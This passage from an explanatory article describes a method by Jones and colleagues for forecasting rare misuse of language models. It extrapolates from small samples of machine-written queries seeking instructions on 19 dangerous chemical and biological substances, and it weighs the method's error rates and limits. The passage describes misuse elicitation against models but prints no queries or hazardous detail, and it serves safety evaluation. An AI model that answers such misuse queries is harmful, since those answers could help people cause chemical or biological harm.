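Jones and colleagues forecast this figure as well, by drawing elicitation probabilities from the measured queries and the extrapolated tail.

The researchers tested the method by having a language model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of the queries and compared them with the results for up to 90,000 others. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000 were that close 86% of the time. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared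 with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

Those results are useful for harms that never appeared in the test set, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety limit. The average error was much larger than the typical one, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The fit depends on only ten queries, so a different sample can give quite a different line.

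The larger query sets in this check came from the same generator as the test queries, not from production traffic, so the experiment shows that the method can extrapolate to more queries of the same kind. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when real users ask different things or attackers adapt to the model's refusals. They also checked the worst-query forecasts only up to 90,000 queries, whereas a deployed model may process billions a day, according to Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*.

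They suggest drawing the test queries from past use, as OpenAI's simulation already does. A developer could replay real conversations, sample many replies to the riskiest ones, and extrapolate from those. Checking such a forecast against production would still take a long time, because the incidents it predicts would be rare there too.
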